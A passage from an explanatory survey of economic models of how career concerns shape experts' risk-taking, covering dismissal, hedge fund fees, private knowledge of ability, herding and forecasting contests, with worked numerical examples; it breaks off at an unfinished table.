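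A worker whom the firm is about to fire would instead pick the highest action if he were kept on for another moment, since only a large change in the firm's opinion could save him. He resembles the expert at 0.35, except that his last effort is good for the firm, while hers is often bad for the client. Kuvalekar and Lipnowski cite a 2019 model by Varas in which a manager about to be dismissed does take a harmful short-term risk.

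Workers close to dismissal make a productive last effort, which undermines a simple firing rule. If the firm fired everyone below some cutoff, workers just below it would work so well that the firm would rather keep them. If it kept them for certain, they would feel safe and slow down again. When high effort is valuable enough, the firm instead fires at random over a middle range of opinion, at a faster rate as its opinion of the worker worsens. Workers in that range do just enough to cover the cost of employing them. Below that range, the firm fires immediately.

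The least productive workers are therefore those who are moderately secure, just above the middle range. They already avoid revealing anything, but the firm is not yet confident enough in them for their average output to be good. The firm gains nothing overall from insecure workers' effort, since its profit is the same as if everyone always picked the lowest action.

Random firing would also change the adviser's incentives in the example. If her employer kept half of the experts who reached the review at 0.35, playing safe would be worth 0.68 to her instead of 0, and her break-even probability would be 0.44, fairly close to the client's threshold of 0.5.

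### Speculating early and hedging after a bad start

Company managers can add risk by speculating or remove it by hedging. Nam, Wang and Zhang (2008), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Risk Management*, find that managers fall into much the same zones. Early in their careers, managers with low reputations tend to speculate, those with high reputations hedge, and those with very high reputations do neither, though they may start to hedge after poor early results. In the example, an expert at 0.80 has no fear of dismissal, but one failure takes her to 0.57, where a second would get her dismissed.

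In their model, the motive to speculate disappears late in a career, when there is less future income to protect, contrary to the idea that people with little time left are the most reckless. Suppose the expert at 0.35 cares a little about her client, so that a success adds 0.1 to her payoff and a failure subtracts 0.1. With her whole career ahead of her, keeping the job after a success is worth 1.52, and she will accept any chance of success above 6%. Near retirement, when everything to do with her career is worth a tenth as much, she wants at least 28%, because she has less to win back by gambling.

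### Steady gains and long shots

An expert may have no safe option. A fund manager has to invest in something, and investors will learn from the result. In Malliaris and Yan's (2015) *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital*, managers choose between two strategies. One usually earns small profits but occasionally crashes, while the other usually loses a little but occasionally wins a lot. Investors can tell afterwards which strategy a manager used, and they replace him if his reputation falls below that of the average newcomer.

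In an example that fits their model, high-ability managers using the steady strategy make a profit 90% of the time and low-ability managers 70%, so a profit multiplies a manager's odds of being high-ability by 1.29 and a crash divides them by three. With the long shot, high-ability managers succeed 30% of the time and low-ability managers 10%, so a win triples the odds and a loss multiplies them by 0.78. The dismissal line is again at 0.40.

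| Reputation | Chance that a high-ability manager keeps his job, steady gains | Chance that he keeps his job, long shot | Better for his job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.67 | 100% | 100% | no difference |
| 0.46 to 0.67 | 90% | 100% | long shot |
| 0.34 to 0.46 | 90% | 30% | steady gains |
| 0.18 to 0.34 | 0% | 30% | long shot |
| Below 0.18 | 0% | 0% | no difference |

A manager at 0.25 prefers the long shot because a small profit would not save him. A manager at 0.55 also prefers it, because a crash in the steady strategy would cost him his job. Losing on a long shot would barely damage his reputation, since investors expect most long shots to lose. Managers near the average, whom investors can easily replace, want whichever strategy is least likely to lose, even if it pays less. So a manager who takes long shots may be desperate or well established.

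When everyone expects a failure, an expert can risk one with fairly little damage to their reputation. The expert at 0.50 in the first example was extremely cautious because a failure there was strong evidence of low ability.

In Malliaris and Yan's model, a manager would give up roughly ten percentage points of return to raise his chance of keeping his job by ten percentage points. He receives a fixed share of the fund's final value each period, so keeping the job for a second period is worth about as much to him as doubling the fund in the first. This estimate is probably too high for real funds, where managers can find other work, and it comes from a model with only two periods.

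After a crash, a manager needs five profits in a row from the steady strategy to get back to where he was, but one successful long shot would be enough. If he faces a review soon, he will therefore want to switch to long shots, even if the steady strategy has become more profitable since the crash.

### When fund managers near closure cut their risk

Hedge fund managers usually earn a share of profits only when the fund rises above its previous peak, its high-water mark. *High-Water Marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) finds that a manager whose contract has no fixed end keeps a constant share of the fund in risky assets, even if he is risk-neutral. After a loss, he earns no performance fees until the fund recovers, but gambling to recover sooner would put at risk the fees he could earn in later years.

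*Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks* (Drechsler, 2011) adds to that model the closure of the fund after large losses and a payoff for the manager when he leaves, such as the value of starting another fund. As the fund falls, the manager has to wait longer for his next performance fee, which makes him bolder, but he also comes closer to losing the fund, which makes him more careful.

A fund manager close to dismissal takes less risk if he would gain little by leaving, if investors close the fund after a fairly small loss, or if he earns high management fees, which he receives whether or not the fund grows. Suppose investors close the fund at 70% of its peak, and the manager earns no management fees and would leave with nothing. Under Drechsler's formula, the share of the fund he puts into risky assets is then proportional to (X − 0.7)/X, where X is the fund's value as a fraction of its peak.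 He takes 59% of the risk he took at the peak when the fund is 15% below it, 22% when the fund is 25% below, and none at the closure line.

With no management fees and no random closures, Drechsler's solution implies that losses make a fund manager take more risk only if his payoff from leaving is worth at least 70%, and usually more, of what the job is worth to him at the fund's peak. Few fired managers can count on that much. He also takes more risk when investors withdraw money faster, because the fund he would be protecting is shrinking anyway. If withdrawals speed up only after losses reach a certain size, he takes more risk past that point and less while the fund is still near its peak. In the published version, *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks* (Drechsler, 2014), the option to walk away also makes him take more risk, though in many cases he never uses it.

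In *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, Lan, Wang and Yang model a manager who becomes more cautious as dismissal approaches. They fit the model to data on how much hedge funds borrow, with a management fee of 2% of assets and a performance fee of 20% of profits. Investors close the fund when it has lost 31.5% from its peak. At the peak, the manager holds $3.18 of investments for each dollar in the fund, and he reduces this steadily to $1.03 as the fund approaches closure. Three-quarters of the value of his pay comes from management fees, which he loses if the fund closes, and in the basic model he leaves with nothing. The option to start a new fund gives him a reason to borrow more.

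Lan and colleagues mention one case in which a fund manager might borrow more as closure approaches, namely when the fund has large running costs that do not shrink with its assets. A small fund that takes little risk then uses up its money on rent and salaries, and moves towards closure even if it makes no bad trades.

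## Experts who know more about their ability than observers do

In most of the examples so far, an expert learns how good she is from the same results that her observers see. Many real experts also know things their observers don't. A surgeon knows which of her successful operations nearly failed, and an analyst knows which forecasts he copied from a colleague. This private knowledge can lead an expert to take bad risks even when she is in no danger of dismissal.

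### When nobody knows the expert's ability

The older result, that career concerns make people too cautious, comes from Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which he wrote in 1982. He asked why a firm would have trouble getting its managers to take sensible risks when it could pay them a fixed wage and ask them to act in its interest. He answered that a manager's next wage depends on how talented other employers think he is, so every investment is a test of his talent. A fixed wage doesn't remove the test, because a rival will bid for a manager who passes it.

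In the first case, the manager picks one project from several, and his superiors can check what he tells them about it. His reputation will stay the same on average whichever he picks. If each point of reputation is worth the same to him, he has no reason to hold back the best one. If he dislikes uncertainty about his future wage, he will say he found nothing worth doing. Among risky projects, he prefers those that could fail for reasons outside his control.

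The problem gets worse when a manager's superiors cannot check a project's odds of success. In Holmstrom's second example, a talented manager's project succeeds with a probability s, between 0 and 1, that only the manager sees. An untalented manager's project succeeds half the time. Nobody, including the manager, knows whether he is talented. The firm gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, so it wants him to invest whenever s is above 0.5.

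If his reputation is 0.50 and observers expect him to follow the firm's rule, a success raises it to 0.60 and a failure lowers it to 0.33, so he will invest only if s is at least 0.75. Once observers expect that, he will invest only if s is at least 0.875. This threshold keeps rising, as it did for the earlier expert who cared only about her reputation, until he never invests.

Holmstrom doubted that the problem was this severe in practice. He noted that pay might rise more steeply at the top, and that a manager might know more about his own talent than the firm does. An undervalued manager would then take risks to prove himself, and "risk-taking in itself would be a signal of talent".

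### When refusing a risk looks like an admission

Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, found that the result reverses in that last case, and an expert who privately knows her ability always takes too many risks. In the model, she chooses between a safe project and a risky one, whose chance of success depends on her ability and on the project's quality. Only she sees the quality, but observers see which project she chose and how it turned out.

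In an example of this kind, the quality of a case can be anything from 0 to 1. A high-ability expert succeeds with a probability equal to the quality, and a low-ability expert with half that probability. The expert's reputation and the client's threshold are both 0.5. She also cares about the client, so a success adds 0.6 to her payoff and a failure subtracts 0.6, on a scale where her whole reputation is worth 1.

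| | Expert does not know her ability | Expert knows her ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation after refusing the risk | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Reputation after a failure | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reputation after a success | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Break-even probability | 54% | 30% |

The left-hand column is Holmstrom's case. Experts of both ability levels see the same cases and know equally little about their own ability, so they refuse equally often, and observers learn nothing from a refusal. An expert can therefore always keep her reputation at 0.50 by refusing. Observers judge the weakest case she accepts as if it were her average one, so she requires better odds than the client does before she accepts a case.

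In the right-hand column, a low-ability expert knows that she needs a case twice as good to have the same chance, so she refuses twice as often. Observers therefore read a refusal as a sign of low ability, and her reputation falls by a third. The two columns differ only in who knows her ability, and that difference reverses the result.

Surprisingly, the failure in the right-hand column leaves the expert better off than a refusal. An expert who tried and failed must have seen a chance of success above 30%, and one who refused must have seen a lower chance. If high-ability experts get good chances more often, as Chen assumes, then having had one is evidence of high ability even if the attempt fails. Anyone who prefers a better reputation will therefore prefer failing to refusing, whether the value of reputation is convex or concave. Holmstrom's result, by contrast, needs a value that is proportional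 or concave, or at least not very convex.

This harms clients. In the example, a low-ability expert should never recommend the risk, because even the best possible case gives her only an even chance of success, yet she recommends it in about 40% of cases. The high-ability expert recommends it in 70% of cases, when the client would want 50%. Neither expert is near dismissal or has a bad record to repair, so gambling for resurrection would predict normal behaviour from both.

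Letting observers check the quality of the case helps prevent excessive caution but not excessive risk-taking. According to Chen, an expert who is as unsure of her ability as observers are shows them the evidence and makes the right choice, but one who knows her ability still takes too many risks.

In firms that monitor their staff closely and evaluate them often, Chen finds it plausible that experts and observers are equally unsure of the experts' ability. She thinks experts are more likely to know more than observers if they are self-employed, or if they have long experience and have watched their own work for years. If so, experts would move from the caution Holmstrom describes towards the recklessness Chen describes as their careers go on.

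I would put more weight on whether anybody notices the refusal. Observers can see that a lawyer who settles has declined to go to trial, but not that a fund manager has passed over a stock. Harbaugh (2023), in *Embarrassment Aversion*, adds that refusing a gamble looks weak if observers expect people to take it and normal if they don't, so either habit can sustain itself. He also explains why dares tend to involve long odds. In one of his examples, someone with a reputation of 0.50 drops only to 0.40 if she loses a gamble with a 20% chance of winning, but to 0.10 if she loses one with an 80% chance. For people who know their own skill, losing the long shot may damage their reputation less than admitting that they were afraid to try.

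The same wish to seem more able can lead people to continue a bad project. In *Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2020), able people succeed sooner but also find out sooner that a project is hopeless. Low-ability people may continue at a loss because doing so gives them a chance of being mistaken for able ones.

### Exaggerating early and digging in later

Ability can also mean learning quickly. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, studied a manager who wants to look like a fast learner and makes a series of investment decisions on one project as new information comes in. They found that he exaggerates his own information at first but eventually becomes too conservative, unwilling to change his investments when he learns something new.

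A small example shows why one motive can produce both. Suppose two honest analysts forecast how far a company's profit growth will differ from the usual expectation, a difference that is typically 10 percentage points. Each receives one new piece of evidence every quarter and gives it the weight it deserves. The evidence is typically off by 5 points for the fast learner and by 20 for the slow learner.

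| Typical size, in percentage points | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast, as distance from the usual expectation | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| First revision | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Second revision | 1.8 | 3.1 |

A fast learner starts out bolder because she can trust what she has found, and she changes her mind less later because her first judgment was nearly right. A slow learner stays close to the usual expectation at first and then has to keep correcting himself.

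Observers who know this pattern will take a bold first forecast as a sign of quick learning and a large later revision as a sign that the first forecast was poor. Both analysts therefore have a reason to overstate the first forecast and later to revise it by less than the evidence warrants, because a proper revision would expose the earlier error. An analyst who exaggerated at the start has even more to hide. Prendergast and Stole connect this reluctance to revise to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's past behaviour.

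Prendergast and Stole's result does not depend on a threat of dismissal, or on the value of reputation being convex or concave. A newcomer with a ten-year contract would exaggerate just as much. He is bold because his record is short and observers still have a lot to learn about him, and he would be bold after a good start as well as a bad one. An expert who gambles for resurrection is bold because his record is bad and he has little time left to improve it.

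The two accounts' predictions differ most clearly after a public mistake. An expert who wants to look like a fast learner will defend the original call, while one who needs a lucky success will back whatever might bring one, even the opposite of what he said before. Behaviour after a mistake is probably a better test than a young forecaster's extreme view, which both accounts can explain. But defending the original call doesn't always make an expert look clever. If good experts' information improves much faster than everyone else's, they will have the best reasons to change their minds, and observers may start to respect a reversal.

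### Risk that reveals ability and risk that hides it

Observers in *The Ecology of Risk Taking* (Degeorge, Moselle and Zeckhauser, 2004) see only the result, whereas Chen's observers see who took the risk. Managers know whether their firm is good or bad, choose how much risk to take, and then sell the firm to investors who have seen one year's earnings.

In their example, a good firm that plays safe earns 3 and a bad one earns 2. A good firm that gambles has a 21% chance of earning 4, a 60% chance of earning 3 and a 19% chance of earning 2. A bad firm that gambles has a 19% chance of earning 3, a 60% chance of earning 2 and a 21% chance of earning 1. Gambling therefore raises the good firm's average earnings to 3.02 and lowers the bad firm's to 1.98, so if firms had no investors to impress, the good ones would gamble and the bad ones would play safe.

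When investors are watching and half of all firms are good, the firms do the reverse, so good firms play safe and bad firms gamble. Investors who see earnings of 3 conclude that the firm is good with a probability of 84%. A good firm that plays safe always earns 3, whereas gambling would lower the probability investors assign to its being good to 71% on average. A bad firm that plays safe earns 2, which reveals that it is bad, but gambling gives it a 19% chance of being taken for a good one.

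If only one firm in ten is good, good and bad firms both gamble. Investors who expected good firms to play safe would see only a 37% chance that a firm earning 3 was good, because most such firms would be bad ones that got lucky. So a good firm tries for 4, which no bad firm can reach. On these numbers, good firms stop playing safe once they make up less than about 17% of all firms.

An expert's reputation, like the share of good firms, is a probability of being good. A very good surgeon with a reputation of 0.10 has reason to take on a spectacular operation, because an ordinary success will look like luck. An observer would struggle to tell her from an expert who is gambling for resurrection, but she is good and faces no dismissal line. In a profession where most people are competent, only the weak ones have an incentive to take such risks.

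Degeorge and colleagues also checked the earnings of 2,462 firms over 24 years and found that better firms had less variable performance, as their model predicts when good and bad firms are about equally common. This is fairly weak support for the model, since a struggling firm's earnings may vary because it has a lot of debt or depends on one product, even if no manager chose to gamble.

In their example, the same gamble helps a bad firm hide among good ones and helps a good firm with bad neighbours stand out. Holmstrom's cautious manager already distinguished between risk that hides ability and risk that reveals it. He preferred projects that could fail through no fault of his own, and minded risk only when it would show whether he was any good.

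In *The masquerade ball of the CEOs and the mask of excessive risk* (Citci and Inci, 2016), neither a chief executive nor her firm knows her ability. The firm will fire her after one period if she then looks worse than average. High and low ability are equally common. Output is her ability plus the gain or minus the loss on the project she picks, and the firm cannot see how risky that project was.

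Suppose an executive is equally likely to be able or weak, and that her ability adds 10 to output if she is able and 4 if she is weak. A sensible project gains or loses 2 and fails a quarter of the time, so it adds 1 on average. Output will be 12 or 8 if she is able and 6 or 2 if she is weak, so the firm can always tell which she is, and she has a 50% chance of losing her job. A riskier project gains or loses 3 and fails 60% of the time, so it loses 0.6 on average. But an able executive whose project fails produces 7, and so does a weak one whose project succeeds. When the firm sees an output of 7, it concludes that there is a 60% chance she is able, and keeps her. It fires her only if she is weak and the project fails, which has a probability of 30%.

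This trick works only if the project is more likely to fail than to succeed. Otherwise the firm would read an output of 7 as a weak executive's lucky success. The gap in ability must also be neither too large nor too small. Citci and Inci suggest that talent matters too much in high-technology research for any project to disguise it, and too little in jobs that follow set procedures.

When ability can take any value within a range, the worst executives are safer than those only slightly below average, because a very weak executive who gets lucky looks like a strong one who was unlucky. When a slightly weak executive gets lucky, the result is too good to be even the best executive's failure, so the firm knows it was luck.

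This executive starts exactly at her dismissal line, where the expert in the earlier examples became extremely careful. Unlike that expert, she has no safe recommendation available, because every sensible project would reveal her ability. The reckless project reveals the least about it.

Risky projects that hide ability appeal to experts who still have a job to protect. They don't help an expert who has already fallen below the standard for keeping her job, because she needs a success that looks like skill. To gamble for resurrection, she needs a risky project that at least seems to reveal her ability.

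### Choosing when to make a prediction

An analyst can often choose both whether and when to make a prediction. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, modelled analysts who may make one prediction about an event with a fixed date, such as an election. A competent analyst may learn the outcome before then, while a quack never learns anything and can only guess. Each analyst knows whether he is competent. Both types care about their reputation before the event as well as after it.

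In the proposed equilibrium, competent analysts speak as soon as they know the answer and otherwise keep quiet. An analyst whose prediction turns out wrong must therefore be a quack, and his reputation falls to 0.

Suppose there are two periods, half of the analysts are quacks, the event has a 50% chance of happening, and a competent analyst who doesn't yet know the answer has a 50% chance of learning it in each period. Suppose also the value of a reputation is the square of the odds. Solving the model's equations then gives the following reputations.

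| | After period 1 | After the event, if right | After the event, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts in period 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Predicts in period 2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Never predicts | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

An early correct prediction must bring a greater reward than a late one, or competent analysts would withhold what they know. But quacks also choose when to speak. If early predictions were better for them in every respect, no quack would wait, so anyone who spoke late would be taken for a competent analyst, and quacks would then want to speak late. Quacks who wait must therefore have a better reputation in the meantime, so making a prediction lowers an analyst's reputation at once, while silence slowly raises it. In longer versions of the model, the immediate penalty grows as the event approaches, and late predictions are less reliable than early ones. The difference in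 reliability is tiny here, with 74.4% of early predictions correct and 73.7% of late ones.

Quacks guess about 80% of the time in this example, slightly more often than competent analysts speak, even though guessing leaves them with an average reputation of 0.33, against 0.56 for silence. Only a very large reward at the top makes that worthwhile. Smirnov and Starkov prove that predictions cannot spread over several dates if the final reward is strictly concave in the odds. Even in the borderline case, where the reward is proportional to the odds, moving from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth more than moving from 0.50 to 0.90. These quacks are gambling for stardom, since they could keep a respectable and rising reputation by saying nothing.

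In Chen's model, experts lose reputation when they decline a risk because high-ability experts accept more cases than low-ability ones. In Smirnov and Starkov's model, analysts gain reputation by staying silent because the reward for stardom leads quacks to make predictions more often than competent analysts, who frequently have nothing to report. If the reward is merely proportional to reputation, Smirnov and Starkov find that all predictions must come on a single date. In their example of that case, quacks guess less often, a prediction raises an analyst's reputation, and silence lowers it, much as a refusal does in Chen's model.

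## Herding, standing apart and contests among experts

Most experts have colleagues who advise on the same questions, and clients compare them instead of judging each expert by her own results alone. An analyst who predicts a fall in a company's profits while nine others predict a rise will look either brilliant or foolish in a few months. If she joins the other nine, nobody will think much about her forecast, whether it turns out right or wrong. It may therefore be safest for her to repeat what the others have said, even if she believes they are wrong.

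### When agreement looks like ability

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled two managers who decide, one after the other, whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each gets a private signal that the project is good or bad. The signal is informative if the manager has high ability and pure noise if the manager has low ability. Neither manager knows their own ability, and both care only about their reputation.

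Their key assumption is that high-ability managers make the same mistakes. Some things about a project's future are impossible to predict, so when a surprise proves one high-ability manager wrong, it proves the other wrong too. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes high-ability managers as observing "a piece of the same truth". Low-ability managers' errors are unrelated to anyone else's.

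Suppose that half of all projects are good, that high-ability managers' signals are right 80% of the time and low-ability managers' 50%, and that both managers start with a reputation of 0.50. The first manager's signal is then right 65% of the time. Observers will raise her reputation to 0.62 if her decision proves right and lower it to 0.29 if it proves wrong. Her expected reputation is 0.50 if she follows her signal and 0.40 if she goes against it. She therefore follows it, and the second manager can infer her signal from her decision.

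The table shows the second manager's reputation afterwards if observers believe that he follows his own signal.

| Second manager's decision | Both start at 0.50 | Both start at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first, and both are right | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Agrees with the first, and both are wrong | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Disagrees with the first, and is right | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Disagrees with the first, and is wrong | 0.13 | 0.18 |

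If his signal conflicts with hers, the two cancel out and the project has an even chance of being good. Two high-ability managers never receive different signals, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them has low ability. If his reputation starts at 0.50, following his own signal gives him 0.33 on average, halfway between 0.53 and 0.13. Copying her gives him 0.56 if observers believe he is following his own signal, so he copies her. Once observers realise that he would copy her whatever his signal was, they learn nothing from his decision and his reputation stays at 0.50, which is still better than 0.33.

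Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for reputation "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This isn't quite true when both managers start at 0.50, since a shared mistake leaves the second manager at 0.46 and a lone success leaves him at 0.53. It becomes true when both start above 0.60. At 0.80, a shared mistake even improves his reputation, because two people who make the same error in a profession full of able people were probably both able and unlucky.

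The client loses when the second manager copies the first. Suppose a good project gains him 2 and a bad one loses him 3, so investing is worthwhile only if the project has more than a 60% chance of being good. The first manager's good signal raises that chance to 65%, and she is right to invest. The second manager's bad signal lowers it back to 50%, at which the client loses 0.5 on average, but the second manager invests anyway. A client who asks for a second opinion and mentions the first one may get no new information.

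A manager close to dismissal has a reason to contradict the first manager instead of copying her. Suppose both managers have a reputation of 0.35 and the second will lose his job unless he reaches 0.40. If observers assume he copies, agreeing leaves him at 0.35. If he contradicts her and turns out to be right, and observers take the contradiction as his honest view, he reaches 0.41 and keeps his job. He would contradict her even when his own signal agreed with hers, because that would give him a 31% chance of keeping his job. As with the blind gambles described earlier, this works only until observers expect it.

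### Herding without shared errors

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required high-ability managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the paper that it usually doesn't.

If the managers' errors are unrelated, the second manager's reputation depends only on whether he is right: 0.62 if he is and 0.29 if he isn't. When the signals conflict and the project has an even chance of success, investing and declining are equally good for him. Scharfstein and Stein's conclusion depends on this tie, which exists only because they start from odds at which a signal by itself gives no information about a manager's ability, exactly 50% in this example.

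If 55% of projects are good, the tie disappears. After the first manager invests, a second manager with a bad signal still puts the chance that the project is good at 55%. He expects 0.47 from investing and 0.43 from declining, so he ignores his signal and invests. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that herding is certain to begin at some point in a long enough line of managers, whatever the starting odds. Herding is stronger when managers share errors.

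Without shared errors, reputational herding works much like copying by people who have no career concerns. Economists showed in 1992 that investors who only want the right answer will rationally ignore their own information once enough predecessors have made the same decision. In the 55% example, a client with a threshold of 50% who could see both signals would also invest. The second manager's copying hurts the client only if the client's threshold is higher than 55%. Analysts who all agree may therefore be protecting their careers or learning from each other.

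### Conforming in the middle

Unlike the managers in these models, those in Zwiebel's (1995) *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* know their own ability, though the market doesn't. Each chooses between the industry's standard project and, if he has access to one, an innovation that is more likely to reach any given level of profit. Zwiebel found that most managers may still turn the innovation down.

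He argues that this happens because firms and markets judge managers by comparing them with their peers. A bad year for the whole industry hurts everyone who chose the standard project, so observers can subtract its effect from each manager's result. Almost no managers choose the innovation, so when it does badly, observers can't tell whether the manager or the conditions were at fault.

Suppose the profits of both projects typically vary by about 10 points, and the innovation earns 1 point more on average. Most of the variation in the standard project comes from conditions that affect all firms equally. After the firm subtracts the effect of those conditions, its estimate of a manager's ability is typically off by only 3 points if the manager chose the standard project, compared with 10 if the manager innovated. The firm dismisses anyone whose estimated ability is below a fixed minimum.

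| Manager's true ability, relative to the minimum | Chance of dismissal, standard project | Chance of dismissal, innovation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 below | 98% | 69% |
| At the minimum | 50% | 46% |
| 3 above | 16% | 34% |
| 6 above | 2% | 24% |
| 12 above | under 0.1% | 10% |
| 24 above | close to 0 | 0.6% |

A weak manager wants the firm to judge him inaccurately, because an accurate judgement would get him dismissed. A manager who is 6 points above the minimum wants an accurate judgement, because he would lose his job only through bad luck. The best managers are safe either way, so they choose the innovation for its extra profit. If a job is worth 100 to a manager and the extra point of profit is worth 1, everyone between about half a point and 22 points above the minimum chooses the standard project. If the innovation earned 10 points more, they would all choose it.

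The general result in the working-paper version, *Corporate Conservatism, Herd Behavior and Relative Compensation*, is that managers of very high or very low ability are more likely than average ones to adopt superior innovations. When the improvement is small, most managers who could adopt it don't.

In the earlier examples, the safe recommendation revealed little about the expert's ability. In Zwiebel's model, the conventional choice reveals the most, and it is safe only for people who would keep their jobs if their ability were judged accurately. Weak managers in his model innovate to hide their ability, as Citci and Inci's executives did with reckless projects, so they are not gambling for resurrection.

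Zwiebel's model predicts a U-shape, in which the strongest and the weakest managers both depart from the standard. A researcher who fitted a straight line to ability and risk might find no relation, even though the threat of dismissal was affecting nearly everyone's choices. But whether the weakest managers depart depends on how much it costs them. In *The delegated portfolio management problem*, a 2009 model of financial intermediaries, those with good reputations pay for private information and those with poor reputations copy them. Copying is cheap, and the model implies that it becomes even cheaper if regulators make funds disclose their portfolios more often.

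### Reasons to stand apart

A manager who has good private reasons to think himself able will be less willing to copy others. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, added such private information to Scharfstein and Stein's model. They found that managers with no private information about their ability herd, and that managers with enough of it "anti-herd", contradicting others too often.

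Suppose both managers have a public reputation of 0.50 and high-ability managers always receive the same signal. The second manager also has private evidence, perhaps from unpublished forecasts, that he has high ability with probability 0.60. If he contradicts the first manager and observers infer that he has this evidence, his reputation will average 0.43, so he does better to copy her and stay at 0.50. If his evidence instead implies a probability of 0.80, his reputation after contradicting her will average 0.67, so he contradicts her. The two choices are equally good when his private probability of having high ability is 0.67.

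But if only promising managers contradicted their predecessors, an unpromising manager could look promising by doing the same. Some unpromising managers therefore contradict their predecessors even though their own information is worse, which leaves their clients worse off.

Avery and Chevalier's model, in which managers learn about their own ability as they work, suggests that they herd when young and stand apart later. Chen's model, in which experts already know their ability, suggests the same pattern. Prendergast and Stole predict the reverse, with newcomers acting boldly and later becoming reluctant to change their decisions. In their model, a manager keeps revising one decision and observers never learn the right answer, whereas Avery and Chevalier's observers see how each decision turns out. Which prediction fits an expert may depend on how soon anyone can check her advice.

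Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, studied the problem within an organisation, where a decision maker can ask advisers before choosing. She found that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict the advice too often, and that some choose not to ask for it even when it is free. Presumably this is because following an adviser's view is no evidence of the decision maker's own judgement. Advisers bias their recommendations in turn, even if they care only about the outcome, because they expect the decision maker to depart from whatever they say. An earlier version, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), stresses that these results do not require the decision maker and the advisers to compete for a job or a wage.

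Competition gives experts another reason to differ. In Effinger and Polborn (2001), *Herding and anti-herding*, an expert is most valuable if he is the only able one. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, the second expert always opposes the first. Otherwise, he may herd.

In a numerical example from Scharfstein and Stein's model, both managers start with a 0.50 chance of being able, and observers assume the second manager's decision follows his own signal. Being able is worth 1 to him if the first manager is able too, and more if he is the only one. When his signal conflicts with her decision, he will contradict her if being the only able manager is worth at least 2.5. When his signal agrees with her decision, he will still contradict her if it is worth about 11. At that point he ignores his own information, and clients learn as little from him as from someone who always copies.

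Few professions pay 11 times as much for being the only good expert. A ratio of 2.5 seems possible where a client needs just one adviser. Competition would do some good there by making the second manager report a conflicting signal honestly.

### Forecasting for a reputation and forecasting for a prize

Forecasters can choose any number, so they can depart from the consensus by a little or a lot. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compared rewarding forecasters with a reputation for having good information and rewarding them with a prize for the most accurate forecast.

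Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, give or take about 1 point. A forecaster's own evidence points to 4% and is also typically off by 1 point. The two estimates deserve equal weight, so his honest forecast is 3%.

If observers believe that he is honest, they can work out from this forecast that his evidence pointed to 4%. But he expects growth of 3%, so he expects them to find that his evidence was off by a point. He would prefer them to think it had pointed to 3%, so he forecasts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster with that evidence would. Concern for his reputation has moved his forecast towards the common view, although there is no other forecaster for him to copy. This holds if he knows no more about his own talent than observers do. A forecaster who knows that he is good has a reason to exaggerate.

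Observers who understand this can't correct for it, because he would then shade his forecast further. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no stable arrangement lets observers recover his evidence exactly. In the simplest arrangement that conveys anything, he reports only whether growth will be higher or lower than usual, which observers translate into forecasts of 2.56% and 1.44%. These forecasts are unbiased but crude. Their typical error is 0.83 points, compared with 0.71 for an honest forecast and 1 with no forecaster. If observers could commit to judging him only by the size of his errors, he would report honestly.

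In a forecasting contest with many entrants, the prize goes to whoever comes closest, so a forecaster has to consider how many others he would share a win with. Most forecasts are close to 2%, because everyone gives some weight to the common view. If he goes slightly above his best estimate of 3%, he is almost as likely to be right, and fewer people will be right with him. When everyone reasons like this, each forecaster gives his own evidence a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.50, and this forecaster's answer rises from 3% to 3.24%.

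This exaggeration does much less damage than the shading does. A reader who knows the contest's rules can recover all the evidence from the 3.24% forecast, and one who takes the forecast literally has a typical error of only 0.73 points.

The worse the forecasters' information, the more a contest makes them exaggerate it. Suppose the common view is 2%, the forecasters' evidence is typically off by 5 points, and one of them has evidence pointing to 7%. His honest forecast is 2.2%, but in a contest he forecasts 2.9%. Forecasters who know almost nothing would all say 2% if they were honest, but in a contest their forecasts spread over the whole range of plausible outcomes. A poorly informed forecaster may therefore make a bold forecast because he wants to win, even if his job is secure.

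### Leaders, laggards and the prize at the top

These forecasters all submit at the same time, with nobody ahead. In contests with an interim score, the usual conclusion is that the leader plays safe and whoever is behind takes risks.

Suppose two fund managers are competing for a promotion that goes to whoever has the better return for the year, and one is 2 points ahead. Each can choose a cautious portfolio, whose remaining return typically varies by 1 point, or a bold one, which has the same average but varies by 3 points. If both are cautious, the manager who is behind has an 8% chance of winning. If he switches to the bold portfolio, his chance rises to 26%. The leader should stay cautious, because if she is bold too, his chance rises to 32%. Switching would improve his chance even if the bold portfolio's average return were almost 2.5 points lower, and his investors would bear that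 loss.

Loss and Renucci (2004), in *When Promotions Induce Good Managers to Be Lazy*, point out that this conclusion holds only if nobody can see how much risk the managers take. They study promotions based on estimated talent. If observers can see that a project was very risky, they learn little from its result and keep roughly the opinion they had before. This suits the favourite but not the outsider, who needs them to change their opinion.

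Suppose a manager is promoted if observers' estimate of her talent reaches a certain level after one project. Their estimate of the favourite starts 5 points above that level and their estimate of the outsider 5 points below, and each estimate is typically off by 10 points. Luck typically moves the result of a steady project by 5 points and that of a risky one by 20.

| Chance of promotion | Steady project | Risky project that observers mistake for a steady one | Risky project that observers recognise |
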